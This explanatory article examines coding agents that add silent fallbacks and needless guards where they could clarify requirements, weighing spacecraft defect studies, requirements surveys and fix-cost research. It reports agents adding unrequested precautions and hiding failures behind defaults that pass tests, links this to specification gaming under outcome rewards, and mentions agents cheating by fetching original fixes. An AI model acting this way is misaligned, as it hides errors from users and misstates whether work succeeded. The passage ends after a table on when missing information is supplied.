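# Coding agents that guard against every edge case instead of clarifying requirements

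## What over-defensive code is, and how a guard can stand in for a question

Over-defensive code checks for failures, or recovers from them, beyond what the task and the available evidence require. Programmers have good reason to write some defensive code, because users enter invalid input and networks drop connections. Over-defensive code has drawn attention since coding agents came into everyday use, because these agents often add checks, fallbacks and extra test runs for cases nobody mentioned, where a human developer might ask what the software should do.

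A guard is code that checks for or handles a possible problem, such as a missing value or a failed connection. A silent fallback is a guard that substitutes a default value when something fails, without reporting the failure to the calling code.

### How a coding agent works and how tests score it

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history), runs commands and edits files to complete a software task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. One user request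 can set off hundreds of these rounds. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes its message. This message usually reports finished work but may also be a follow-up question, so an agent needs no special mechanism to ask something.

Researchers usually score a coding agent's work with tests. A test is a short program that runs the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, decide whether its work counts as a success. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how to make tasks with such tests in bulk. An automated pipeline takes a change that developers have accepted into a public project, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. The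 agent then receives the problem description and the old version, and the tests produce a single result for its work, pass or fail.

That verdict can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to produce more of whatever earned a reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished work passes. *The Verification Horizon* points out that test-based rewards of this kind depend only on the final state of the repository. (The Qwen Team adds separate monitoring to catch cheating, such as fetching the original fix from the internet.) Adding a needless check or running the same tests a tenth time doesn't lower an outcome reward. But asking a question doesn't repair the repository, and if nobody is there to answer, the tests fail.

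### The missing price

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent this file and asks for a program that imports the orders and reports total sales:

```
order,quantity,price
1001,2,15.00
1002,1,
1003,4,5.00
```

Order 1002 has no price, and the owner's request does not cover that. The task is underspecified because its wording allows at least three sensible readings, each calling for different behaviour.

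| What the program does | Orders recorded | Total sales | Average order | Sensible if a blank means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the file | 0 | None until someone corrects the file | None | The export went wrong |
| Skips the row | 2 | 50.00 | 25.00 | The order was an abandoned draft |
| Counts the price as zero | 3 | 50.00 | 16.67 | The item was a free sample |

An agent working in the programming language Python might well write this:

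```python
def read_price(row):
    try:
        return float(row["price"])
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0
```

The function `float` turns text into a number. If the text is blank, it raises an error, which would normally stop the program and print a message. The `except` line catches the error and the surrounding function returns 0.0 instead, so the rest of the program receives the same value for a blank as for a free item.

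An ordinary test gives the importer a file in which every row has a price, then checks the total. The last two lines never run, so the test passes. If the file happens to contain a blank price and the test only checks that the import finishes, the fallback still passes, while unguarded code crashes. So on tests written without bad prices in mind, the fallback does at least as well as unguarded code and sometimes better. To write a test that catches the fallback, a programmer would first have to decide how the importer should handle a blank price. *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing*, a short post by a programmer, describes a similar function that returns zero when a database query fails, and also notes that the code is more likely to pass tests only because it fails silently. That function logs a warning, but its caller still gets zero whether the stored value is zero or the connection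 was lost.

If order 1002 was for a machine that sells for 400, true sales were 450 but the books show 50. The customer's invoice is for zero, and the stock records show one machine gone with no income against it, so the product appears to lose money. The guard also affects more prices than its writer probably intended. `float` rejects "1,250.00" because of the comma, so an order with that price would also be entered at zero. Anyone who notices the shortfall months later will need the original file to work out which zeros were gifts, because the imported data has the same zero for a gift and for a price the guard replaced.

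### Writing a guard settles a requirement

A requirement is a statement of what the software must do or a condition it must meet. A specification error is a requirement that is missing, wrong, ambiguous or misunderstood, while a coding mistake is an error in implementing a correct requirement. If the agent had added quantity to price instead of multiplying them, that would be a coding mistake. The silent fallback works as the agent intended, so if the owner wanted the file rejected, the error is in the agent's understanding of the requirement.

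Writing a guard means choosing how to handle a case. For a blank price, whoever writes the guard picks a row of the table above. Leaving the guard out is also a choice, because Python then halts the import with an error, which in effect crudely rejects the file. But the owner sees the error the first time a price is blank and can object. If an agent substitutes zero and says so in its closing message, the owner can reverse the choice with one sentence. A silent fallback also makes a choice, but without an error or message to alert the owner.

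*The Verification Horizon* notes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. A blank price is such a counterexample. An agent that writes a guard for it has found a case the owner's instructions don't cover. That is useful information, but the fallback hides it.

DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, reports a case of this kind among more than 15 applications that its researchers built with five coding tools. A journal app was meant to summarise the user's entries by calling an outside AI service, which required a secret key that only the user could supply. The agent put in a placeholder instead of asking for the key. The call failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day. The agent needed a fact from the user rather than a decision about a preference, but the guard took the place of the question in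 the same way.

Hidden tests will rarely reveal such choices, partly because good tests should accept any reasonable one. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, includes a task only if any reasonable fix would pass its hidden tests. If a task doesn't specify how to handle a blank price, a fair test must either allow the agent to reject it, skip it or treat it as zero, or not test blank prices at all.

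This leaves a lot of room. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took agents' solutions that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, and had two language models compare each one with the human developers' fix. Both models found a difference in behaviour in 57% of the passing solutions. About a third differed in edge cases, such as empty or missing values. The models could have misjudged some solutions, and a difference is not necessarily an error, since the problem report may have permitted both behaviours. The permitted differences are the most relevant here, because in each one the agent made a choice that the tests did not check.

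### When a guard is waste, good engineering or a guess

The same few lines of code can deserve quite different verdicts depending on what the agent knows about the case.

**The case cannot occur.** Suppose the orders come from a database that refuses to store a blank price. A check for blanks is then unnecessary, and it misleads the next programmer to read it, who will conclude that blanks happen. *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* (2026), an essay by a programmer, lists the typical forms: ad hoc checks on the type of a value, retries wrapped around a failing function, and tests of conditions that the program already guarantees. It recommends strict static typing, in which the programmer declares what kind of value each variable may hold and a tool checks those declarations before the program runs. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for customers using its Claude models, offers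 a sample instruction that tells the agent not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation for "scenarios that can't happen", and to validate only where outside data enters the system.

**The case can occur and the right behaviour is obvious.** The importer may fetch its file over a network, and the download can fail. Retrying once or twice and then reporting the failure is good engineering, and an agent that stopped to ask about it would be a nuisance. The owner's file is also outside data, so Anthropic's rule supports checking it, but the rule doesn't cover what the program should do when the check fails.

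**The right behaviour depends on what the owner wants.** The blank price is one such case. It calls for clarification, which means asking the person who set the task for a fact or decision that the agent cannot find for itself. Salesforce's engineers describe the division of work this way: "Agents resolve lookups; humans decide what needs judgment." If the repository contains a note that blank prices mark free samples, or an older importer that rejects such files, the agent should read that instead of asking.

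It is hard to tell an obvious behaviour from one that depends on the owner. An agent that assumes a blank means zero will not see a question to ask, and a human programmer can make the same mistake. An agent that does see the question still has to weigh the interruption against the consequences of guessing wrong. Customers can shift that balance either way through their instructions. Anthropic publishes one sample instruction that tells the agent to infer the most useful likely action when intent is unclear and proceed, using its tools to find missing details. Another tells it to hold off and offer information or recommendations instead. A failure to ask may therefore reflect the agent's instructions as much as its training.

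### Over-defence in code and in process

Over-defence is any defensive work beyond what the task and the available evidence require, whether in the code itself, such as an unnecessary guard, or in the process that produced it. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work, catalogues both kinds using 18,922 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. Automated screening and then expert review left 5,574 stretches of work in which an agent took precautions the evidence didn't call for, and the researchers sorted these into 44 recurring situations.

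Over-defensive code includes checks for missing values that an internal rule already excludes, locks against simultaneous writes where only one process ever writes, and silent defaults for data whose format the project itself controls. An agent's process can also be over-defensive, as when it backs up files that version control can already restore or runs the full test suite when an automated system is already assigned to do so. Asking can be excessive too, as when an agent asks the user to reconfirm a decision they have already made.

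Surplus process uses time and computing while the agent works, but may leave behind only a stray backup. Surplus code stays in the program, where people must read and maintain it and sometimes discover problems it was hiding. Tests are poor at detecting either kind. Luo and colleagues found that 92.7% of the runs in which agents went beyond what the evidence warranted still passed the tests for the task.

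Over-defence in code is the only kind that can settle a requirement for the finished program, but most of it doesn't, because a check for an impossible case is clutter and decides nothing. Counting surplus guards therefore doesn't measure how many questions an agent should have asked.

### Specification gaming

If a reward cannot distinguish a sound program from one that conceals its failures, training may teach a model to conceal failures. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, the designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block is fairly difficult, and the arm instead flipped it over, which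 put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

"Specification" here means the shop owner's requirements for the importer, whereas in "specification error" it meant the measure that designers used to reward the robot. A coding agent works under both kinds of specification, and the hidden tests that produce its reward may not cover the requirement that the owner forgot to state.

Sources disagree on whether silent fallbacks are a case of specification gaming. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke guesses that they are a by-product of reinforcement learning, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed in training. *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* instead attributes redundant checks to tunnel vision about the immediate problem.

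## Defect records and surveys: where specification errors arise

Studies of spacecraft software attribute more serious failures to requirements that nobody wrote down or that developers misunderstood than to coding mistakes. An agent that concentrates on checks and tests may therefore miss the larger source of failures. But the same studies describe serious failures that an ordinary guard would have prevented, so they support adding checks as well as asking questions.

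The evidence comes from defect logs and surveys. A defect log lists problems that testers, operators or users reported, usually with a description, an analysis and the eventual fix. A researcher later reads the entries and assigns each one a cause. Every entry refers to something that happened, but the assigned cause depends on the researcher's judgement. Surveys collect practitioners' beliefs about which problems trouble their projects, and can reach many more companies.

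### Safety-related errors on Voyager and Galileo

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines errors that engineers found in the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, during integration and system testing. Lutz classed an error as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic, and counted 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo.

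Lutz then traced each error to three successive causes. The first was the fault in the program. The second was the human error behind that fault, such as a developer misreading an interface specification, which sets out how two components exchange data and commands. The third was a weakness in the working process that made the human error more likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers.

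About half of the faults were behavioural (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo): the software had the right function but performed it incorrectly. In operating faults, the software lacked an operation it needed. Conditional faults nearly always involved a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73% of them were safety-related. Interface faults were incorrect interactions with other components.

These types describe only what was wrong in the program. A behavioural fault could come from a coding mistake or a specification error, and asking the second "why?" shows which. Misunderstood requirements were the main cause of behavioural, operating and conditional faults. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the development team and other teams, often the systems engineers, rather than within the team.

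Lutz traced some safety-related errors to a failure to recognise requirements, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of these. Errors without safety consequences more often began in the design phase, so the finding applies best to safety-related errors.

A later review of spacecraft software problems, described in an article published by NASA (2013), reached a similar result. Most of its 130 root causes came from a poor understanding of "the requirements and design of a function or interface", not from coding errors. The phrase covers design as well as requirements, so the number of strictly specification errors could be much smaller.

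Lutz's operating faults, however, are evidence in favour of guards. The omitted operation was often a reasonableness check on data entering a module, so some of these dangerous errors were missing guards. One of Lutz's six recommendations is therefore to include requirements for "defensive design", which cover input checks, error handling, protection against overflow (a number too large for the space that stores it) and the system's behaviour under unexpected conditions.

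Lutz wants the requirements to specify this defence. Engineers decide what the spacecraft should do with an implausible reading, and the programmer implements their decision. For the shop's order importer, the equivalent would be a line in the owner's request saying how to handle blank prices.

### Requirements that emerged after the code was written

A programmer can ask about a missing requirement only if someone knows the answer or can decide it. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, studied requirements that were discovered late. They read 326 reports of unexpected behaviour from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, and 189 reports of the highest criticality from seven spacecraft already in flight. For each report they recorded when the problem appeared, what triggered it, what the engineers fixed and what kind of fix they made. Both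 researchers classified every report separately and then settled their disagreements, so the result depends less on one person's opinion.

Sixty-five of the test reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%) involved a new requirement or a new understanding of an existing one.

| What came to light | What the engineers did | Test reports | Flight reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | Changed the software | 35 | 11 |
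| An unexpected interaction between requirements | Changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Staff had misunderstood correct behaviour | Improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Staff had misunderstood correct behaviour | Changed nothing | 22 | 4 |

Most of the 11 software changes made in flight were guards. In seven cases engineers added a way to handle an unusual event, and in the other four they compensated for failed or degraded hardware. On one mission an outflow of debris temporarily blinded the spacecraft, and it had trouble determining its position. The engineers then added requirements for the software to withstand similar events.

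A programmer probably could not have learned about the debris by asking, because it surprised everyone. A good question might still have led the engineers to decide what the spacecraft should do whenever it lost its view. The shop's blank price is different, because the owner probably knows what a blank means and hasn't said. The table's first row combines requirements that someone has but hasn't stated with requirements that nobody has thought of. Asking can reveal the first kind, but testing under odd conditions and a cautious general guard are likely to do more for the second.

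The last two rows show a different danger. In one case, a tester sent commands to a switched-off hardware unit and expected the system to reject them. Instead, the commands ran when the unit restarted, which turned out to be the required behaviour. A programmer with the same expectation might have added a guard to discard the commands, which would have broken something the spacecraft needed. Lutz and Mikulski recommend keeping such false alarms on record, because behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator.

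Engineers could also leave the code alone. After one failure in which two streams of data went out at once, they introduced an operating rule that allowed only one at a time. Such a rule avoids the risk of altering flight software, but it works only if people follow it every time. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, advise putting newly found requirements into the software instead, particularly where a mistake would have severe consequences.

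Their 2004 article also draws on a larger set of 463 test reports. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 218 of these, and 46 of the changes (21%) supplied a missing or incomplete requirement. In flight, the figure was 11 of 44 (25%). Most software fixes therefore had some other cause. The count omits an important kind of specification error, in which developers misread a documented requirement.

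### Missing code in aerospace failures

The most direct evidence in favour of guards comes from Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA review of 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. Prokop judged that additional code could have averted 22 of them (40%). Only ten (18%) were programming errors in the traditional sense, such as mistyped keywords or processes that interfered with each other's timing.

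The 40% is a judgement made in hindsight, as Prokop acknowledges, and a different reader could easily classify several borderline incidents differently. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its software converted a number to a smaller format without protection against overflow. The review counts this as a programming error rather than missing code, although protecting the conversion would have meant adding code.

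Missing code is also not the same as a missing requirement. In 2007, F-22 fighter jets lost navigation and communication when they crossed the international date line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line, and suggests that a test under realistic flight conditions might have exposed the problem sooner. Prokop judges that nine of the 55 incidents (16%) arose from something the project team could not reasonably have known beforehand.

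Eight incidents in the review began with unexpected sensor readings, and Prokop classed seven of those as missing code. They include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which 346 people died after the software responded to faulty sensor input. One of the seven, however, shows the danger of a guard that simply discards suspect readings. The company ispace lost its Hakuto-R lander in 2023 after the software rejected altitude data during the descent to the Moon. A program may need the reading it discards, so someone still has to decide what it should do when its data looks wrong.

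The software produced wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents and stopped or fell silent in only eight. Prokop notes that a silent failure is usually easier to detect. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when a program stops responding, will catch a crash but not a wrong number, so a silent fallback that turns a crash into a wrong number can keep the timer from catching the failure.

These incidents don't show how much defensive code is enough. NASA's teams collected cases that had caused harm, lost time or revenue, or come close to disaster. Guards that worked left no incident to collect, and needless guards usually don't cause one either. The review shows that missing guards can be disastrous in aerospace, but it doesn't estimate how often an extra guard would have helped in ordinary software.

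### What practitioners call their worst problems

Spacecraft are a small and unusual part of the software industry. NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), a series of international surveys, gives a wider view of requirements engineering, the work of finding out and writing down what software must do. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers collected in 2014 and 2015 from 228 companies in ten countries. One representative of each company (or of each autonomous unit in a large one) picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21. The representatives also marked the problems they considered a major cause of project failure.

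| Problem | Companies naming it among their five worst | Of those, companies blaming it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Communication flaws between the team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets, such as changing goals | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract, open to several readings | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
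| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |

The first and fourth problems resemble what a coding agent faces when its task is underspecified. But the survey listed only problems with requirements or the project around them, so its ranking cannot show that these are more common or more harmful than coding errors.

The list included "gold plating", which means building features without corresponding requirements and is the human habit that most resembles over-defence. It did not make the top ten. Since the tenth problem had 42 mentions, at most 18% of companies named gold plating among their five worst problems. An earlier run, with 58 respondents in Germany, had placed it ninth or tenth. In the larger survey, it reached the top five in only one group, medium-sized companies that planned their projects in advance instead of working in short cycles. Two of the four companies in that group named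 it.

The low rank does not show that unrequested work does little harm. A customer or manager can see an unwanted feature, but only people who read the code can see a surplus check deep inside it, and few of them seem to have answered the survey. Brazil supplied 74 of the 228 companies. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) reports that, of the 71 Brazilian respondents with a valid answer about their role, 32 were project managers and only four were developers.

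When respondents explained incomplete or hidden requirements in their own words, they most often said that the people responsible were poorly qualified or lacked experience. Each of these explanations made up about 9% of the 91 causes given. The most common effects were missed deadlines, rework after implementation and poor quality. In one of the four companies just mentioned, the respondent wrote that "the team believes to be very qualified to understand the business". Méndez Fernández and colleagues took this as a hint that developers who get too little customer feedback may assume they already know what the customer needs.

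Asking customers does not always solve the problem, because they can be unavailable or undecided. One respondent wrote, "Customer is busy and skips meetings". Twenty companies cited customers not knowing what they wanted as a cause, and eight of these were among the 39 large companies that used agile methods (developing software in short cycles with frequent feedback). An evaluation that always supplies a patient, fully informed client would therefore make asking look easier than it was for these companies.

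The researchers acknowledge that their survey records perceptions, which may be biased. Participation was by invitation, and 126 of the 354 organisations that started the questionnaire did not finish it. Safety-critical systems were less common in the sample than business systems. But incomplete or hidden requirements ranked first in both the German run and the larger survey, so that result at least doesn't depend on a single sample.

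### Where "half of all defects" comes from

The survey's 48% is unrelated to the older claim that around half of all software defects are requirements defects, so it does not support that claim. The older claim is also hard to trace.

Leffingwell (1996), in *Calculating Your Return on Investment from More Effective Requirements Management*, gives two figures for the share of errors that come from requirements, 41% and 56%. The 41% comes from a study of a US Air Force project, which Sheldon and colleagues published in *IEEE Software* in 1992. Errors in logic design made up another 28%. Readers can check how the errors were counted in that article, but the figure describes only one project from more than thirty years ago.

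The 56% figure is further removed from its source. Leffingwell takes it from a 1984 book chapter by Tavolato and Vincena, who were quoting the software consultant Tom DeMarco, and does not mention how many projects or errors it was based on. Packt's *The Importance of the Requirements Stage*, part of a textbook, also credits statistics from DeMarco's 1978 work for its chart of where errors arise. Until someone produces the original count, the 56% is best treated as a remark by an experienced consultant.

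Some sources cite Barry Boehm for larger shares. A paper distributed by IBM cites his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* for the claim that 85% of defects originate in requirements work. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* (Berry, 2004) cites Boehm "and others" for a range of 65–75%, which covers requirements and design together. Requirements alone cannot account for more errors than requirements and design combined, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same set of errors.

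Some of the people repeating these numbers had products to sell. Leffingwell's paper recommends a requirements tool called RequisitePro, and calculates that $19,900 spent on the tool and training would return between 153% and 913% over the first project. QRA Corp promotes automated analysis of requirements documents by citing the claim that more than half of engineering errors originate in requirements. This commercial interest may help explain why the numbers spread so widely without details of who counted what, though it doesn't make them false.

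Newer counts from real defect logs are also inconclusive. In *Distribution of Requirements Defects*, Berry (2021) examined one company's list of defects awaiting repair. Berry traced 51 of 66 defects (77%) to missing "D" requirements in projects that followed a fixed sequence of phases, and 60 of 68 (88%) in agile projects. These lecture slides don't define "D", but they relate the split between "G" and "D" requirements to an older one between variations and exceptions. If D requirements correspond to the exceptions, most of these defects arose in the unusual cases that agents tend to guard against.

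Such high shares warrant caution. Berry attributed all 68 agile defects to one of the two kinds of missing requirement and none to coding mistakes, though the programmers very likely made some. More likely, the company's list held only certain kinds of defect, or the classification counted some coding mistakes as missing requirements. It is hard to tell, because this study, unlike the spacecraft study, had no second person classifying the tickets.

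Lutz and Mikulski attributed about a fifth of the software fixes in their rover tests to missing requirements, while Berry's share for the whole list is more than four fifths. Part of that gap must come from real differences between spacecraft and company software, and part from the rules for deciding what counts as a missing requirement. None of these shares can simply be applied to coding agents. Estimating the share for agents would require a log of defects in agent-written code, a published rule for telling a specification error from a coding mistake, and at least two people applying the rule independently.

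## Effort records: what specification errors cost when found late

Looking for requirements defects early saves effort only if they take more effort to fix later. The usual claim, known as the delayed issue effect, is that a defect costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a project. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, repeats Boehm and Papaccio's 1988 figure that requirements defects that reach users can cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct as those caught near their origin. McConnell's own rule of thumb is 10 to 100 times.

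The largest study of recorded fix times does not support multipliers of that size. Typical fix times rose at most threefold before delivery, and nearly all the increases could have been due to chance. But the study did not cover fixes after delivery, and it measured the effort of fixing an error rather than the damage a wrong program does in use.

McConnell argues that specification errors found late take more work to fix because many later decisions depend on a few early ones. Changing one sentence of a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation. If the shop owner says at the outset that the importer should reject blank prices, the agent writes one line differently, but if the owner says so after an invoicing program and a stock report rely on the zeros imported in their place, someone has to check those too.

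### Boehm's curve

The best-known evidence is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which plots the relative cost of fixing an error against the phase in which the team found it. The data came from large 1970s projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. For such projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches its users.

The flatter, dashed line on the same chart represents small projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) put the increase for small, noncritical systems closer to 5:1 than 100:1. They also qualified the claim that a fix after delivery costs 100 times more by adding the word "often". A shop's order importer therefore belongs closer to the dashed line.

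Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, searched for the evidence behind the claim that errors cost more to fix when found late, and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. The four company studies did not publish their data points, so nobody can reanalyse them. In two of the four, it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money.

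Other reports give widely different figures. At a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery took 137 and 117 times as much effort as early fixes on large projects. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some types of noncritical defect took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. McConnell cites a 1998 report from Hughes Aircraft for a tenfold increase in cost between requirements analysis and system testing. Menzies and colleagues take the same report, which covers more than 66,000 defects, as evidence that costs need not grow exponentially or rise at every phase. The report's tables are partly obscured, so this disagreement is hard to settle.

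### NASA's cost-escalation study

In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues produced some of the highest published figures. They set the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase at one unit and estimated the cost of finding the same error later.

| Phase in which the team finds the error | Relative cost of the fix |
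|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing or build | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The cost estimates come from three methods: a bottom-up costing, a breakdown of total project cost, and a top-down calculation for a hypothetical project. At least the last is a model rather than a record of what a project paid. For errors found in operation, the highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on the method or the assumptions.

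The figures are also for a combined hardware and software system, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. Changing such a system late may mean rebuilding a physical part, and engineers can't easily reach a satellite in orbit. Ordinary business software doesn't have these problems.

The NASA paper lists nine earlier sources for the effect, and Menzies and colleagues checked the evidence behind each. Four were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. One gave no data, one was missing from the bibliography, and one extrapolated from the defect counts of a single project. Only Boehm's book used actual project cost data. The highest ratio in the list, 1,000 for an error found in testing, came from the source that gave no data.

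### The chart nobody can trace

Many web articles rely instead on a chart from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". *Rubric*, a note on the history of the claim, examines a set of ratios in a textbook by Roger Pressman. By those ratios, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites the institute's 1981 course notes.

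Hillel Wayne, a programmer who teaches formal methods, reports in *I ****ing hate Science* that Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the institute and concluded that, if it existed, it was an internal training programme rather than a research body. Wayne says that, as far as anyone knows, the chart is made up. The course notes may have drawn on real projects, but the chart is not evidence until someone produces the underlying study.

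### Fix times in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on newer data. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in which developers log their time and defects and a trained coach checks the records. The institute's database held 47,376 defect logs from 212 projects completed between 2006 and 2014. The researchers excluded 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects, leaving 171. The median project had a team of six, lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code.

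For each defect, developers recorded the phase in which it arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers then calculated its fix time:

```
fix time = working time spent on the task / number of defects removed in it
```

If three people each spend 30 minutes in a review and remove six defects, the review uses 90 minutes of working time, which counts as 15 minutes per defect. That time covers noticing the problem, preparing a repair and checking it.

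The researchers chose this measure because developers' own estimates for each defect left out meetings and test runs. They acknowledge that it can overstate the time per defect when a slow set of tests finds few defects. That would make late fixes look slower, so it can't explain why the effect didn't appear. But the measure also averages time across the defects in a session. If one of the six defects took an hour and the other five took six minutes each, all six would be recorded as 15 minutes. The slowest fixes may therefore have taken longer than recorded.

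These are the results for defects that arose in the requirements phase:

| Activity in which the team removed the defect | Median fix time (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review (by the author) | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements inspection (by a group) | 12 | 40 |
| Design review | 10 | 34 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit testing | 10 | 40 |
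| Integration testing | 33 | 95 |
| System testing | 24 | 126 |

To see whether the differences could be chance, the researchers used a procedure called Scott-Knott. It takes all the defects that arose in one phase, groups them by the activity that removed them, and looks for the division into two sets that maximises this score:

```
(m / l) × (μm − μl)² + (n / l) × (μn − μl)²
```

Here *l* is the size of the whole collection, *m* and *n* are the sizes of the two sets, and each μ is the typical fix time in the collection or set. A high score means the two sets differ a lot from the whole. The procedure accepts the division only if it passes two checks. Repeated resampling of the data must show, with 99% confidence, that the gap is not due to chance. A fix time picked at random from the slower set must also be longer than one picked at random from the other set at least 60% of the time.

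None of the eight activities in the table differed significantly from the others. Across all five phases of origin, the procedure separated only one group, planning-phase defects found in unit testing. Their median was 24 minutes, compared with 8 in requirements review.

Errors may still take longer to fix when found late. The median fix time for integration testing is about 2.5 times that for requirements review, and the 90th percentile triples by system testing. Fix times varied so widely that the statistical test could miss a real twofold or threefold increase.

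The researchers also used a strict test for the effect, which required the time in a phase to exceed the total for all earlier phases. The six medians before integration testing add up to 67 minutes, so the integration testing median of 33 minutes would have had to more than double to qualify. The study is strong evidence against a fiftyfold increase in projects like these, but a modest increase remains plausible.

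In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones plots about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and finds a modest increase in fix time. In the fitted curves, fix time grows roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a defect found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later. Jones treated all neighbouring phases as equally far apart, and a different assumption could change the curve's shape.

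The 171 projects were mostly small, and all their teams had chosen a disciplined process. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so the process may have kept the effort of late fixes low. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that promotes this process. The researchers do not claim that delay never makes fixes harder, and they suggest that it may still do so in very large systems.

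The study's lack of data after delivery matters most here. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older curves climb steeply well before delivery, so a nearly flat line up to that point already contradicts them. That is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but the study can't test McConnell's figure of 50 to 200 times, which concerns defects that have reached users.

### The effort of a fix and the harm before it

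Once users have the software, the work of fixing an error may be a small part of the harm the error causes. A programmer can repair the order importer by replacing the line that returns zero with one that reports the problem, which takes about the same few minutes in the sixth month as in the first. Until then, each order with a blank price may send another customer an invoice for zero. The harm depends on how heavily people use the program and how long the error goes unnoticed, and a silent fallback can hide an error for a long time.

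McConnell's most dramatic example is the failure of two American space missions in 1999 because of software errors that nobody found before launch. Nobody could correct the software afterwards, and the losses ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. An average of fix times leaves out such losses.

Getting the fix to users also takes work. In a reply to a reader, Jones notes that many devices lack a suitable connection for updates, so customers must return them or an engineer must visit. A shop that runs the importer on its own computer can replace it in minutes.

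Averages also obscure the few errors that take a long time to fix. Wayne cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the errors that took longest to fix, six days or more, included features that interfered with each other and unacceptable performance of the whole system. Wayne tentatively argues that such problems are easier to catch in requirements and design than in code. If so, asking early how two features should work together could save days, compared with perhaps minutes for a question about the wording of an error message.

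### When an agent does the rewriting

McConnell's argument assumes that people must make all the dependent changes by hand. Agents have made that work much cheaper. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent removed a central design rule from a 717,000-line program, which affected 189 files. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model use, excluding the cost of people's time. For smaller repairs, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports average costs between $0.06 and $1.73 per change, depending on the model and whether an external checker gave it feedback. Those repairs corrected violations of known rules, so nobody first had to find out what the customer wanted.

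*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* still maintains that defects take less work to fix early, because one caught in the specification requires editing a paragraph, while the same defect caught later requires a set of connected code changes. The paper repeats McConnell's argument but does not measure the difference in effort.

Experiments that vary when an agent learns a requirement come closer to one. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. On 18 variants of code-repair tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

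| Missing information | Supplied after 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| A constraint | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| An input, such as a data source | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

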